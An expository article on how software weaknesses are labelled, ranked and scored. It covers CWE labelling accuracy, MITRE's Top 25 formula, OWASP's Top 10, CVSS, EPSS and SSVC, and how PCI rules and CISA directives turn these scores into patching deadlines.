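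The type of flaw explains part of the variation. Labels for flaws in PHP software, which is common on websites, matched exactly in 66 percent of cases, or 85 percent when the audit allowed for ambiguous cases. For Rust, a newer language designed to prevent memory errors, the figures were 32 and 70 percent. PHP flaws are mostly familiar web mistakes that everyone describes in the same words, while the flaws that remain in Rust programs often lie near the boundary between two broad classes. Even for Rust, which had the worst result of any language in the audit, only about 6 percent of labels contradicted the evidence.

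So a label usually points to the right part of the catalog but not always to the right entry. For example, Bojanova (2019) listed 15 CWE entries for buffer errors alone. An analyst who sees a heap-based overflow can choose CWE-122 or its parent, CWE-787, and either would be correct. The choice matters little to an administrator fixing one flaw, but much more to anyone counting labels, as MITRE has done since 2019 to rank weaknesses.

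### From expert opinion to a formula

MITRE and the SANS Institute, a security training company, published the first Top 25 in January 2009, relying on the judgment of experts from more than 30 organizations. The 2011 edition drew on surveys and interviews with developers, security analysts, researchers and vendors. The next edition came in 2019, when MITRE replaced the surveys with a calculation on NVD's records, which SecurityWeek (2019) called a major shift.

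MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula, which has three steps:

- Frequency = (records with this weakness − fewest for any weakness) ÷ (most for any weakness − fewest for any weakness)
- Severity = (average CVSS score of those records − lowest score in the data) ÷ (highest score in the data − lowest score in the data)
- Danger score = frequency × severity × 100

The first two steps put both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. The table below applies the formula to four invented weaknesses, in a set of records whose individual CVSS scores run from 2 to 10.

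| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Danger score | Score with a double logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,010 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| B | 610 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 15.0 | 61.6 |
| C | 310 | 9.6 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 69.6 |
| D | 10 | 9.2 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For B, the frequency is (610 − 10) ÷ (3,010 − 10), or 0.2, and the severity is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.75. Their product times 100 is 15.

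A ranks first although it is the least severe of the four, and the danger scores put the weaknesses in the same order as a simple count of records. Counts vary much more than average CVSS scores, so one common weakness stretches the frequency scale and leaves most of the others near zero. Here A has ten times C's frequency, while C has less than twice A's severity, so the product of frequency and severity follows the counts.

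Galhardo and colleagues (2020), in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, found this effect in the real data. MITRE's description implied that frequency and severity counted equally, but the formula strongly favored frequency and almost ignored severity in lists of every length they produced. To correct this, they took the logarithm of the counts twice, which pulls the large counts closer together and makes their distribution more like that of severity. The last column of the table applies this step before putting the counts on the 0 to 1 scale, which moves C to first place and A to third.

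The better order depends on what the list is for. MITRE argues that a mistake developers rarely make does not belong on the list, however severe its effects, and a company planning training for its programmers might agree. A company worried about a single flaw that could shut it down would prefer the revised order. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (2020) applied several simple measures to flaws published in 2019 and found that the top-ranked weaknesses varied with the measure, the perspective and the type of CWE entry.

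A message signed Joe on the CWE Board's mailing list in December 2025 named five weaknesses that have kept appearing on the Top 25 since 2009. They include SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in other visitors' browsers. Experts chose the weaknesses in 2009, but a formula determined the 2025 list. These five are therefore more likely to have kept appearing because programmers keep making the same mistakes than because nobody updated the list.

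### The 2025 edition

The latest Top 25, which MITRE released in December 2025, draws on 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. MITRE's team first flagged records whose labels were too abstract or commonly misused, and records whose descriptions contained keywords that suggested a different weakness. This gave the team 9,468 records to check, or 24 percent of the total.

A language model with access to the whole CWE catalog then suggested more specific labels, and the team asked the 281 numbering authorities that had published the records to review them. Of these, 170 replied, covering about 26 percent of the flagged records. MITRE does not report how many replies corrected a label and how many confirmed it, so the error rate can't be worked out from them. The team also reviewed some of the remaining records itself. One authority that publishes many records had often labeled the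 same flaw with both a specific weakness and its more abstract parent, which counted the flaw twice, so the team deleted the parent labels.

A change in the counting rules had a larger effect. In earlier years MITRE converted each label to the nearest entry in View-1003, the short list that NVD uses, and dropped labels with no match there. In 2025 it used the labels as people had assigned them. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives the example of CWE-269, improper privilege management, which fell off the list with 219 records. Under the old rule, MITRE would have counted its more specific "children" with it, for a total of 633, and it would probably have stayed on. Its disappearance is therefore not a sign that programmers had become better at managing privileges.

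The same change can split one problem into several entries. Out-of-bounds write ranks 5th on the 2025 list, and its child, heap-based buffer overflow, ranks 16th. This is the abstraction bias that Christey and Martin had described, since how finely MITRE divided flaws affected which problems made the list.

Labeling seems to be improving. The publishing authority supplied a CWE label for 67 percent of records in the 2025 data, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Labels that MITRE discourages as too vague fell from about 10 to about 5 percent of those on the Top 25. Part of this fall comes from the new counting rule, but MITRE still found a decrease when it applied the old one.

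### Common flaws and the flaws attackers use

CISA's notice announcing the list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), describes its entries as "the most critical weaknesses adversaries exploit." The ranking formula combines a count of the flaws that researchers and vendors publish with CVSS base scores, which estimate how bad an attack could be. Neither measures what attackers do.

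MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applies its Top 25 formula to 182 exploited flaws from KEV. Cross-site scripting falls from 1st on the Top 25 to 10th among exploited flaws. OS command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes a command to the operating system, rises from 9th to 1st, and missing authentication for a critical function rises from 21st to 4th.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) gives the number of exploited flaws beside each entry. That number is zero for both the third entry, cross-site request forgery, and the fourth, missing authorization. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user never intended. Missing authorization means that a program fails to check whether a user may do what they ask.

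Some of the difference may come from how people find flaws. Scanning tools easily detect certain weaknesses, which raises their numbers in CVE whether or not attackers care about them. KEV can include only flaws that somebody noticed being exploited. A forged request looks like an ordinary one from an authorized user, and part of the attack happens outside the victim's network, so defenders could miss many of these attacks. The 182 records are also too few to settle the order of ten weaknesses confidently. Still, a security team that worked down the Top 25 in order would reach OS command injection, the most common weakness in those records, only after eight others.

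This alone does not prove that the list misdirects effort. A programmer can prevent cross-site scripting and command injection in the same week, and a company may have good reasons to fix common flaws that nobody has yet attacked. The list would misdirect effort if people used its ranking of published flaws to decide which attacks to expect, and CISA describes the list in a way that encourages them to do that.

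### OWASP's web Top 10: data and votes

OWASP has published a Top 10 of risks to web applications since 2003. Its entries are much broader than CWE's. For example, "injection" includes SQL injection, OS command injection and, in recent editions, cross-site scripting. CVE mostly records flaws in products that many customers use, and a flaw in one company's own website usually gets no CVE number because only that company has to fix it. OWASP therefore asks security firms and other organizations for their findings from testing applications.

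Raw counts of these findings would be misleading, because an automated scanner may report the same mistake on every page of a website, while a human tester reports it once and notes that it occurs throughout. Suppose testers examine ten applications. A scanner finds cross-site scripting 4,000 times in one of them, and human testers find one access control mistake in each of six others. Scripting is far more common by count, but it affects only 10 percent of the applications, while access control mistakes affect 60 percent. OWASP used the share of applications affected to choose categories for its 2017 edition. For the 2021 edition it kept that measure and added CVSS data on how easy each class of flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does.

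Test data are also limited because testers find only what they know how to look for. Researchers have to discover a new kind of flaw before tool makers can build a test for it, and this process can take years. OWASP therefore reserves places on its list for the opinion of practitioners. For the 2017 edition, it chose eight categories from data on more than 100,000 applications and programming interfaces, and the other two with the help of a survey that more than 500 people answered. The 2021 edition used the same split.

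OWASP adopted this arrangement after a dispute over its first draft of the 2017 Top 10. The draft, published that April, added a category called "Insufficient Attack Protection" for applications that could not detect, block and respond to attacks. Critics soon noticed that Contrast Security, which sells software that protects applications while they run, had suggested the category. One of the company's founders had earlier chaired OWASP. Many buyers and auditors treat the Top 10 as a checklist, so including the category would have given companies a reason to buy such products.

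Others objected to the category itself. The rest of the Top 10 described flaws in an application, such as a page that builds SQL commands from text a user types. The new category described the absence of an extra defense, so an application with no flaws could have failed it. Supporters reasonably answered that few applications are free of flaws and most could not detect attacks. Neither argument depends on who proposed the category, but its origin made it hard for OWASP to defend the draft on its merits.

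OWASP rejected the draft, put new people in charge of the project, asked for more data and ran the survey. The final version, published in November 2017, had no category for attack protection. Its tenth item, chosen through the survey, was "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring," which covers the failure to notice attacks. This brought back part of the rejected idea, with support from people who had nothing to sell as well as from vendors. Vendors' employees can vote too, so a survey does not remove commercial influence, but it makes it harder for one company to place an item on the list by itself. OWASP still used both data and a survey for its 2025 edition.

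## CVSS: what a severity score measures

MITRE's formula for the CWE Top 25 averages the CVSS scores of the flaws in each class, and OWASP used CVSS data in the 2021 edition of its web Top 10. Both rankings therefore depend on what the scores measure and how reliably people assign them.

### One scale for every vendor

In the early 2000s, Carnegie Mellon's CERT center (CERT/CC), Cisco, Symantec and Internet Security Systems each rated vulnerabilities in its own way. In July 2003 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, commissioned a common system. The study group included people from all four organizations and from Microsoft, eBay, Qualys and MITRE. NIAC's *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) said anyone must be free to use the system, because "a closed standard will not be widely implemented and will not survive." According to a Cisco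 press release from September 2005, the Department of Homeland Security introduced CVSS that February. FIRST took it over the same year.

CVSS metrics are the questions an analyst answers about a flaw. NIAC divided them into three groups, which every later version has kept. Base metrics cover what stays the same about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. Temporal metrics, which version 4.0 calls Threat metrics, cover what changes, such as whether working attack code exists. Environmental metrics cover a particular user's circumstances. Vendors and databases usually publish only the Base score, so that is what people normally mean by "the CVSS score."

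| Version | Year | Main changes to the Base metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2005 | Asked whether an attack is remote, complex or needs a login, and how much harm it does |
| 2 | 2007 | Added intermediate answers for complexity and for attacks from a local network |
| 3.0 | 2015 | Separated user interaction from complexity and added Scope, which asks whether harm spreads beyond the flawed component |
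| 3.1 | 2019 | Clarified the definitions but kept the Base formula |
| 4.0 | 2023 | Replaced the formula and Scope, and added finer questions about how an attack works |

CVSS version 1 had no broad review before its release. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) describes how FIRST's CVSS group then had several organizations score the same flaws and compared the results. Cross-site scripting caused many of the disagreements, because some analysts rated the harm to the vulnerable website while others rated the harm to visitors whose browsers ran the malicious script.

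The group has since settled this question in three ways. The rule in version 2 was to rate only the effect on the website. Version 3 raised the score if the harm reached something outside the website's control, such as a visitor's browser. Version 4.0 has separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems.

Such changes alter scores even when the flaw stays the same. In a Red Hat comparison, a flaw that leaks information from the operating system's kernel to a local user scores 1.9 under version 2 and 3.3 under version 3. A buffer overflow in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, went from 5.4 to 6.3. A trend that combines scores from several versions therefore partly reflects these revisions.

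### The version 3.1 formula, worked through

An analyst answers eight questions to produce a version 3.1 Base score. FIRST assigns a number to every possible answer except those about Scope, which decide which form of the formula applies.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Answers and their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From where can the attacker strike? | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
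| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must somebody else do something? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Does harm spread beyond what the flawed component controls? | Unchanged or Changed |
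| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | How much secrecy, correctness and availability does the victim lose? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0, for each of the three |

If Scope is Unchanged, the calculation is:

- Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × Impact sub-score
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

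A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

The MOVEit flaw gets the most severe answer to every question except Scope, which is Unchanged. The Impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.915, which makes Impact 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Impact and Exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

Now suppose the attack worked only if a user clicked a link. User Interaction changes from 0.85 to 0.62, which reduces Exploitability to 2.84 and the sum to 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. The Critical band starts at 9.0, so requiring a click lowers the rating from Critical to High, which can give a company more time to fix the flaw.

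Each further kind of harm adds less to the score than the one before. One High impact gives an Impact subscore of 3.6, two give 5.2 and three give 5.9. The kinds of harm count equally, so a flaw that only lets a stranger read every file on a server gets the same score, 7.5, as one that only lets a stranger crash it, though a bank and an emergency call center would probably disagree about which is worse.

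When Scope is Changed, FIRST calculates Impact as 7.52 × (sub-score − 0.029) − 3.25 × (sub-score − 0.02)^15. It also multiplies the final sum by 1.08 and assigns larger numbers to the Low and High answers for Privileges Required. The MOVEit answers would then score 10.7, which the formula caps at 10.

### Fitting numbers to opinions

FIRST's specification does not justify the individual constants or the power of 15. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) explain where these numbers came from in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a NIST report. In 2014 and 2015, FIRST's CVSS group used the metrics to describe a set of real flaws and sorted the flaws into five levels of severity. It then hired mathematicians from Deloitte & Touche to find a formula that would put each flaw's score in the range for its level.

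The CVSS group could not find a formula that worked for every flaw, because adjusting a constant to fix one error caused worse errors elsewhere. The group accepted errors of up to half a point. In FIRST's example, a flaw that the experts considered High may score from 6.6 to 9.3, so its published label may be Medium or Critical. The version of the MOVEit flaw that needs a click scores 8.8, which is 0.2 points short of Critical and within this tolerance.

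### Arithmetic on ordered categories

In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC objected to the formula's use of arithmetic on ordered categories. For example, an attack over a network is worse than one from an adjacent network, which is worse than a local one, but nobody has measured by how much. The formula nevertheless assigns them numbers that put the first gap at 0.23 and the second at 0.07, then multiplies those numbers by the ones for unrelated questions.

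The critics included people who had worked on CVSS. Art Manion of CERT/CC, one of Spring's co-authors, had been in NIAC's study group and belonged to FIRST's CVSS group. Manion (2017) had already criticized the system in a talk called *Desperately Seeking Severity*. Aitel (2019) recommended Spring's paper to a security mailing list under the heading *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. CVSS version 3.1 reduces 2,592 combinations of answers to at most 101 scores.

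Spring then worked with NIST and members of the CVSS group on the 2022 report, which tested whether the formula gives the results its maintainers want, even if nobody can justify its form. Twelve experts from the group compared pairs of the 66 answer combinations that cover 90 percent of the flaws in NVD and judged which was more severe. A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one, and Mell and colleagues looked for the scores closest to the formula's that fit this ranking. These differed from the formula's scores by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula also gave the right severity band for 65 of the 66 combinations.

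This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinions about common flaws. The study left out about 2,400 less common combinations and did not examine whether the flaws that experts consider severe do more damage.

The report conceded that such arithmetic is "invalid in most cases" and defended it only for ranking flaws. That defense doesn't cover some other uses of the scores. MITRE averages them for the Top 25 and multiplies the result by frequency. OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for AI, raises a CVSS score according to an agent's capabilities. Both calculations assume that a one-point difference means the same anywhere on the scale, which the test did not show.

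### Version 4.0: expert rankings in place of the formula

FIRST dropped the formula in version 4.0, which allows 15 million combinations of Base, Threat and Environmental answers. Experts can't rank that many, so the CVSS group first sorted them into 270 sets of roughly equal severity. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines the sets by five characteristics:

- how easily an attacker can reach the flaw (three levels)
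- whether the attack has to overcome defenses or special conditions (two levels)
- how much harm it does to the vulnerable system, and how much that harm matters to the user (five levels)
- how much harm it does to other systems (three levels)
- whether attackers already use it, or attack code exists (three levels)

The product 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 is 270. A flaw reaches the top level for ease of access only if an attacker can exploit it over a network, without an account or help from a user. If a user has to click something, the flaw drops to the middle level.

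Experts compared representative flaws from the sets, and the group used their answers to rank all the sets. The experts then marked the boundaries between severity bands, keeping the bands compatible with version 3. The group spread the sets in each band across that band's scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High. To score a flaw, software looks up the score for its set in a table and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst one in the set.

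For that last adjustment, the software counts the steps between the flaw and the worst one in its set, so the method still does some arithmetic on ordered categories. FIRST intends the adjustment to be no larger than the experts' uncertainty about the ranking. The score is now easier to explain than one from a formula with a power of 15, because most of it comes from direct judgments about which flaws are worse. These are still judgments about severity and not records of attacks.

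### Severity read as risk

NIAC is partly responsible for the most common misuse of CVSS, which is treating the score as a measure of risk. Its 2004 report said the score represents "overall severity and risk," although it assigned the user's circumstances to the Environmental metrics. FIRST now says that CVSS measures only severity.

Many users still treat the score as a guide to risk. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS. Of these, 59 percent used CVSS to decide which flaws to deal with first and 56 percent used it in risk assessments. Only 55 percent used the Temporal or Environmental scores at work, although 70 percent wanted to adjust the Base score with at least one of them. The survey can't show whether CVSS alone decided the order or was one factor among several.

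Adding Temporal metrics made little difference in version 3.1. Suppose a flaw has a Base score of 9.8, an official patch, no known attack code, and reports so doubtful that the flaw may not exist as described. These are the mildest possible values, and they reduce the score to 9.8 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.92, which rounds up to 7.8 and is still rated High.

Version 4.0 gives threat information more influence, since whether attackers use a flaw helps determine which set it belongs to. It also introduced labels that show which metrics a score includes, such as CVSS-B for Base metrics only and CVSS-BTE for Base, Threat and Environmental metrics. If nobody sets the Threat metric, the score is calculated as if attackers were already using the flaw.

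The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that companies add both kinds of information and suggests how to do it in stages. But companies have to do this work themselves, and one that lacks the staff to describe its own systems will go on using the worst-case score its vendor publishes.

Spring and colleagues also complained that CVSS left out consequences for human life, for example when a flaw affects a medical device. An Environmental metric in version 2 had covered potential loss of life, but version 3 had no equivalent. Version 4.0 again lets users account for possible injuries when they calculate an Environmental score. Vendors can also flag a danger to safety, but the flag doesn't change the score.

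### The same flaw, different scores

Wunder and colleagues also had each participant score four flaws, chosen at random from eight common ones. They focused on three metrics that experienced users had called difficult.

One flaw let attackers take over a computer when somebody opened a malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat. About 60 percent of participants called this a Local attack, as FIRST's guidance recommends, because the fault is in a program that opens files on the victim's machine. Most of the others chose Network, reasoning that the PDF arrives by email or from a website. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on whether Scope changes, and the split was similar for every flaw where the researchers examined Scope.

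If the other answers follow FIRST's recommendations, the Acrobat flaw can score 7.8, 8.6, 8.8 or 9.6, depending on these two choices. The first three scores are High and 9.6 is Critical.

Participants also disagreed about whether cross-site scripting requires user interaction. In one form, the victim has to click a malicious link, and 76 percent said it does. In the other, the script is already on a page and runs when anyone visits it. FIRST counts the visit as an interaction, but only 58 percent of participants did.

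People who had used CVSS for longer scored no more accurately, but those who consulted FIRST's documents as they worked did better. About 30 percent of participants had never read the documents. One participant chose Physical for the Attack Vector to force a low score for a problem that seemed minor.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, mixed with two they had not seen. Of these participants, 68 percent changed the severity band of at least one repeated problem. Because each person had two chances to change, the rate for a single problem was lower, between 34 and 56 percent. Overall, 51 of 118 repeated ratings changed (43 percent).

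Typical disagreement is probably lower than these results suggest, because the researchers deliberately picked difficult cases and gave participants only short descriptions. Two of the four problems in the second round were failures to take a precaution, such as hiding a web server's version number, and some participants did not count these as vulnerabilities at all. But the difficult cases included examples of the three weaknesses at the top of the 2022 CWE Top 25, so analysts meet such problems regularly. A 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues cite, found that 38 percent of evaluations under CVSS version 2 gave a different severity from NVD's.

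About 85 percent of the participants found CVSS inconsistent, but 80 percent still considered it useful, mainly as a shared way to tell customers and colleagues how serious a flaw is.

In version 4.0, FIRST changed two of the three disputed metrics. It removed Scope and divided User Interaction into Passive, such as visiting a page that contains a malicious script, and Active, such as clicking a malicious link. These definitions address specific arguments that participants made. The study tested only version 3.1, so it can't show whether people agree more often under 4.0. Disagreements have become harder to notice since NIST stopped routinely adding its own score as a second opinion.

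### Do attackers use the flaws with high scores?

A company that repairs high-scoring flaws first hopes that these include the ones attackers will use. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether they do in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), using the method that medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not, to see how many in each group were exposed to a suspected cause. Allodi and Massacci treated exploited flaws as the disease cases and a high CVSS score as the suspected cause.

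Allodi and Massacci found that fixing flaws because they had high scores was no better than fixing flaws picked at random. Published code demonstrating an attack was a much better warning sign, and the sale of an attack on criminal markets was the best.

Their result undermines using the CVSS score alone to decide what to fix, but it does not make CVSS useless. The scores were not designed to predict attacks, and a severe flaw that nobody has attacked may still deserve attention because an attack would do so much damage. The study also used older scores and could count only the attacks that security companies had noticed.

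### EPSS: estimating the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) addresses the question that Allodi and Massacci asked. Another group at FIRST runs it, and one of its creators, Sasha Romanosky, had been in NIAC's study group. Every day it publishes an estimated probability, for each CVE flaw, that somebody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A statistical model produces the estimates from information such as the flaw's age, the vendor and whether attack code is public. The model is trained on records of past attacks, so no analyst has to judge how severe a flaw is.

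FIRST compared EPSS with CVSS on about 139,000 flaws, of which attackers tried to exploit about 3,850 in October 2023.

| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of exploited flaws included | Share of chosen flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7.0 or higher | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS estimate of 10% or higher | 3% | 63% | 65% |

Attackers tried to exploit 2.8 percent of all these flaws and 4 percent of those the CVSS rule selected, so the rule was only slightly better than a random choice. This is close to what Allodi and Massacci had found. The EPSS rule required about a twentieth as many repairs, but it missed about 1,400 exploited flaws, more than a third of the total. A company could catch more by choosing a threshold below 10 percent, but it would have to repair more flaws.

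FIRST was testing its own product here, with data from sensors that can't detect every attack, and it has since released a newer model. An EPSS estimate also applies to the whole internet. A flaw in specialist hospital software may have a tiny probability because few organizations run it, even though an attack on one of those hospitals could be disastrous.

EPSS estimates can also be too low for flaws that attackers have already used, because EPSS does not treat past exploitation as a reason to expect more. FIRST advises users to put direct evidence of attacks ahead of the estimate. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring, who also worked on the 2022 NIST report, proposed combining a flaw's past EPSS estimates into a probability that somebody has already exploited it. This could also help show how many exploited flaws are missing from KEV, but they said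 they needed industry data to measure how well the method works.

### SSVC: a decision in place of a score

Spring and several of the other CERT/CC critics also developed an alternative to scoring, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It uses decision trees, in which each answer leads to the next question until the user reaches a recommended action. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) sets out different trees for different users, since a vendor deciding whether to write a patch needs different information from a company deciding whether to install one.

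A company uses its decision tree to assess whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the affected system is, how useful the flaw is to an attacker, and how much harm an attack could do to people and to the company's work. The result is one of four actions: defer the repair, make it at the next scheduled maintenance, make it sooner than that, or make it immediately.

In June 2023 attackers were already exploiting the MOVEit flaw, so an organization that used the program on an internet-facing server to transfer patient records would have reached one of the two urgent outcomes. An organization that ran it on an isolated network for files of little value would see the same Base score of 9.8, but its tree could lead to scheduled maintenance.

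SSVC avoids the objection about arithmetic because nobody adds or multiplies the answers. An organization can read the whole tree and change any outcome it disagrees with. CERT/CC has expressed CVSS 4.0's severity ratings as decision tables of this kind, without numerical scores.

The trees still depend on people's judgments. Two analysts may disagree about how exposed a server is, just as they disagree about an Attack Vector, and the disagreement may lead directly to different actions. Shared sources can supply some of the answers, though. KEV covers known attacks, and since 2024 CISA has published its own answers to several SSVC questions for many CVE records.

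SSVC is also harder to test than EPSS. Researchers can compare EPSS's predicted probabilities with the attacks that followed, but an SSVC tree depends partly on how much an organization cares about different kinds of harm, so two organizations can correctly reach different decisions about the same flaw. SSVC's four outcomes are also too few to rank thousands of findings. A company with 300 flaws marked for immediate repair still has to choose which to fix first, and may go back to EPSS or CVSS for that.

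## How the catalogs came to set priorities and legal duties

A company can usually choose whether to use CVSS, EPSS, SSVC or none of them. But if a shop takes card payments online, its contract requires it to fix almost every flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or above on its internet-facing systems, although FIRST says the score does not measure risk.

### The card industry's pass mark

The PCI Security Standards Council, which five card companies founded in 2006, writes the security rules for businesses that handle card data. Banks and card companies impose these rules by contract, though no legislature passed them. They can fine a business that breaks the rules or stop it from taking cards.

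At least once every three months, a company approved by the PCI Security Standards Council must scan the business's internet-facing systems. The business fixes what the scan finds and repeats the scan until it passes. The Council describes a passing scan as one that finds no flaw scored 4.0 or higher and nothing that causes an automatic failure, such as a default password. Qualys, a scanner maker, mentions a few exceptions to the 4.0 rule in its help page *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status*.

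The CVSS 3.1 formula shows how strict this rule is. Suppose a stranger can exploit a flaw over the internet without an account or help from a user, but learns only a little confidential information. Impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41, and Exploitability is 3.89, which add up to a score of 5.3, so the scan fails. It also fails if the attack needs a user to click something, which lowers the score to 4.3. If the attack instead depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, the score is 3.7 and the scan passes. The rule therefore covers nearly every flaw that an outsider can easily exploit, even if nobody has exploited it.

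The Council is more flexible about scans inside a company's network. Holloway and Bloomfield explain in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* that companies address the flaws found there according to their own risk ratings, and Tevora's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Vulnerability Scanning* says CVSS is optional for these scans. Companies can't use their own method for external scans, probably because an outside scan can identify a flaw but reveals little about the business, so a fixed number is the easiest rule to check.

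The rule makes businesses look for flaws four times a year, which many small shops would probably not do otherwise. Its effect on theft is much harder to establish, because a passing scan shows that a business met the standard on one day, but not whether its staff would have prevented more theft by working on something else.

The pass mark has also stayed at 4.0 while CVSS scoring has changed. The Council published its first guide for scanning companies in March 2010, when CVSS was at version 2. Version 3 gives many flaws higher scores, so some that would have passed under version 2 now fail. Qualys says its scanner imports scores from NIST, which no longer analyzes every flaw.

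### Federal deadlines

The US government has changed its rules more readily. The Department of Homeland Security can issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. Since 2019, three of these directives have set deadlines for fixing flaws, each on a different basis.

| Directive | What sets the deadline | Deadlines | MOVEit flaw on an internet-facing server |
|---|---|---|---|
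| BOD 19-02 (2019) | CVSS severity | 15 days for Critical, 30 for High | 15 days after CISA detects it |
| BOD 22-01 (2021) | Listing in KEV | A date on each entry, usually two or three weeks away | 21 days after listing |
| BOD 26-04 (2026) | Four questions, including whether KEV lists the flaw | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next system upgrade | Probably 3 days |

The 2019 directive applied to systems reachable from the internet. CISA scanned them and counted each deadline from when it first detected the flaw. Agencies had a deadline for fixing a Critical flaw even if nobody was attacking it, but none for a Medium flaw that criminals were using.

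CISA created KEV to correct this. A flaw can enter the catalog only if it has a CVE identifier, attackers have used it, and agencies can do something about it, such as install a patch. Its score does not matter. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive did not penalize those that missed a deadline.

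CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, replaced both earlier directives. It asks four questions, each with two possible answers:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

The last two questions come from SSVC. CISA publishes answers to all but the first for every CVE identifier, so an agency only has to work out which of its systems are exposed. The deadlines no longer depend on CVSS. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies have three days in the worst case, when an exposed system has an exploited flaw that attackers can automate to gain total control. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* adds that the flaws posing the least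 risk can wait for the next system upgrade.

Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and must start meeting the new deadlines by 7 December. CISA was already setting very short deadlines in October. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away, although it was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded. CISA also stopped publishing its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on 28 September, a decision that *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) connects to the directive.

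CISA was able to drop the CVSS score after seven years because it runs KEV and writes the directives itself. The payment card rule is harder to change because it is written into contracts with a very large number of businesses and into the software that scans them. How hard a rule is to change depends partly on how many people would have to adapt.

### How fast organizations fix KEV entries

The best evidence that KEV has an effect is that organizations fix the flaws on it faster than other flaws. CISA reported in September 2023 that federal agencies fixed KEV flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. In 2024 Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security from the outside, found that organizations of all kinds fixed KEV flaws about three and a half times as fast as other flaws. It also found that federal agencies met CISA's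 deadlines more often than organizations that were not required to.

These comparisons probably overstate KEV's effect. Flaws that attackers use get more publicity, so administrators would have fixed many of them quickly anyway. Federal agencies' better record is stronger evidence that the directive mattered, though agencies also differ from companies in staff, budgets and software.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of KEV flaws in 2025, and that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days (Heaton, 2026, *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*). They had fixed 38 percent the year before, according to Tenable. About 31 percent of breaches now start with an exploited vulnerability, which has overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in.

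Verizon's figures show that a short, well-chosen list has not been enough to get most of these flaws fixed. They don't show that the federal directive failed, because they cover many organizations that CISA cannot give orders to. The finding weakens the charge of misdirection, since it is hard to blame a list's order for harm when most organizations have not finished the work at the top of the list.

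### Lists in purchase contracts

CISA's directives do not bind the companies that sell to the government, but agencies can put the same requirements in their contracts. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says CISA has told agencies to check whether their contracts with companies that run their systems allow the agencies to comply.

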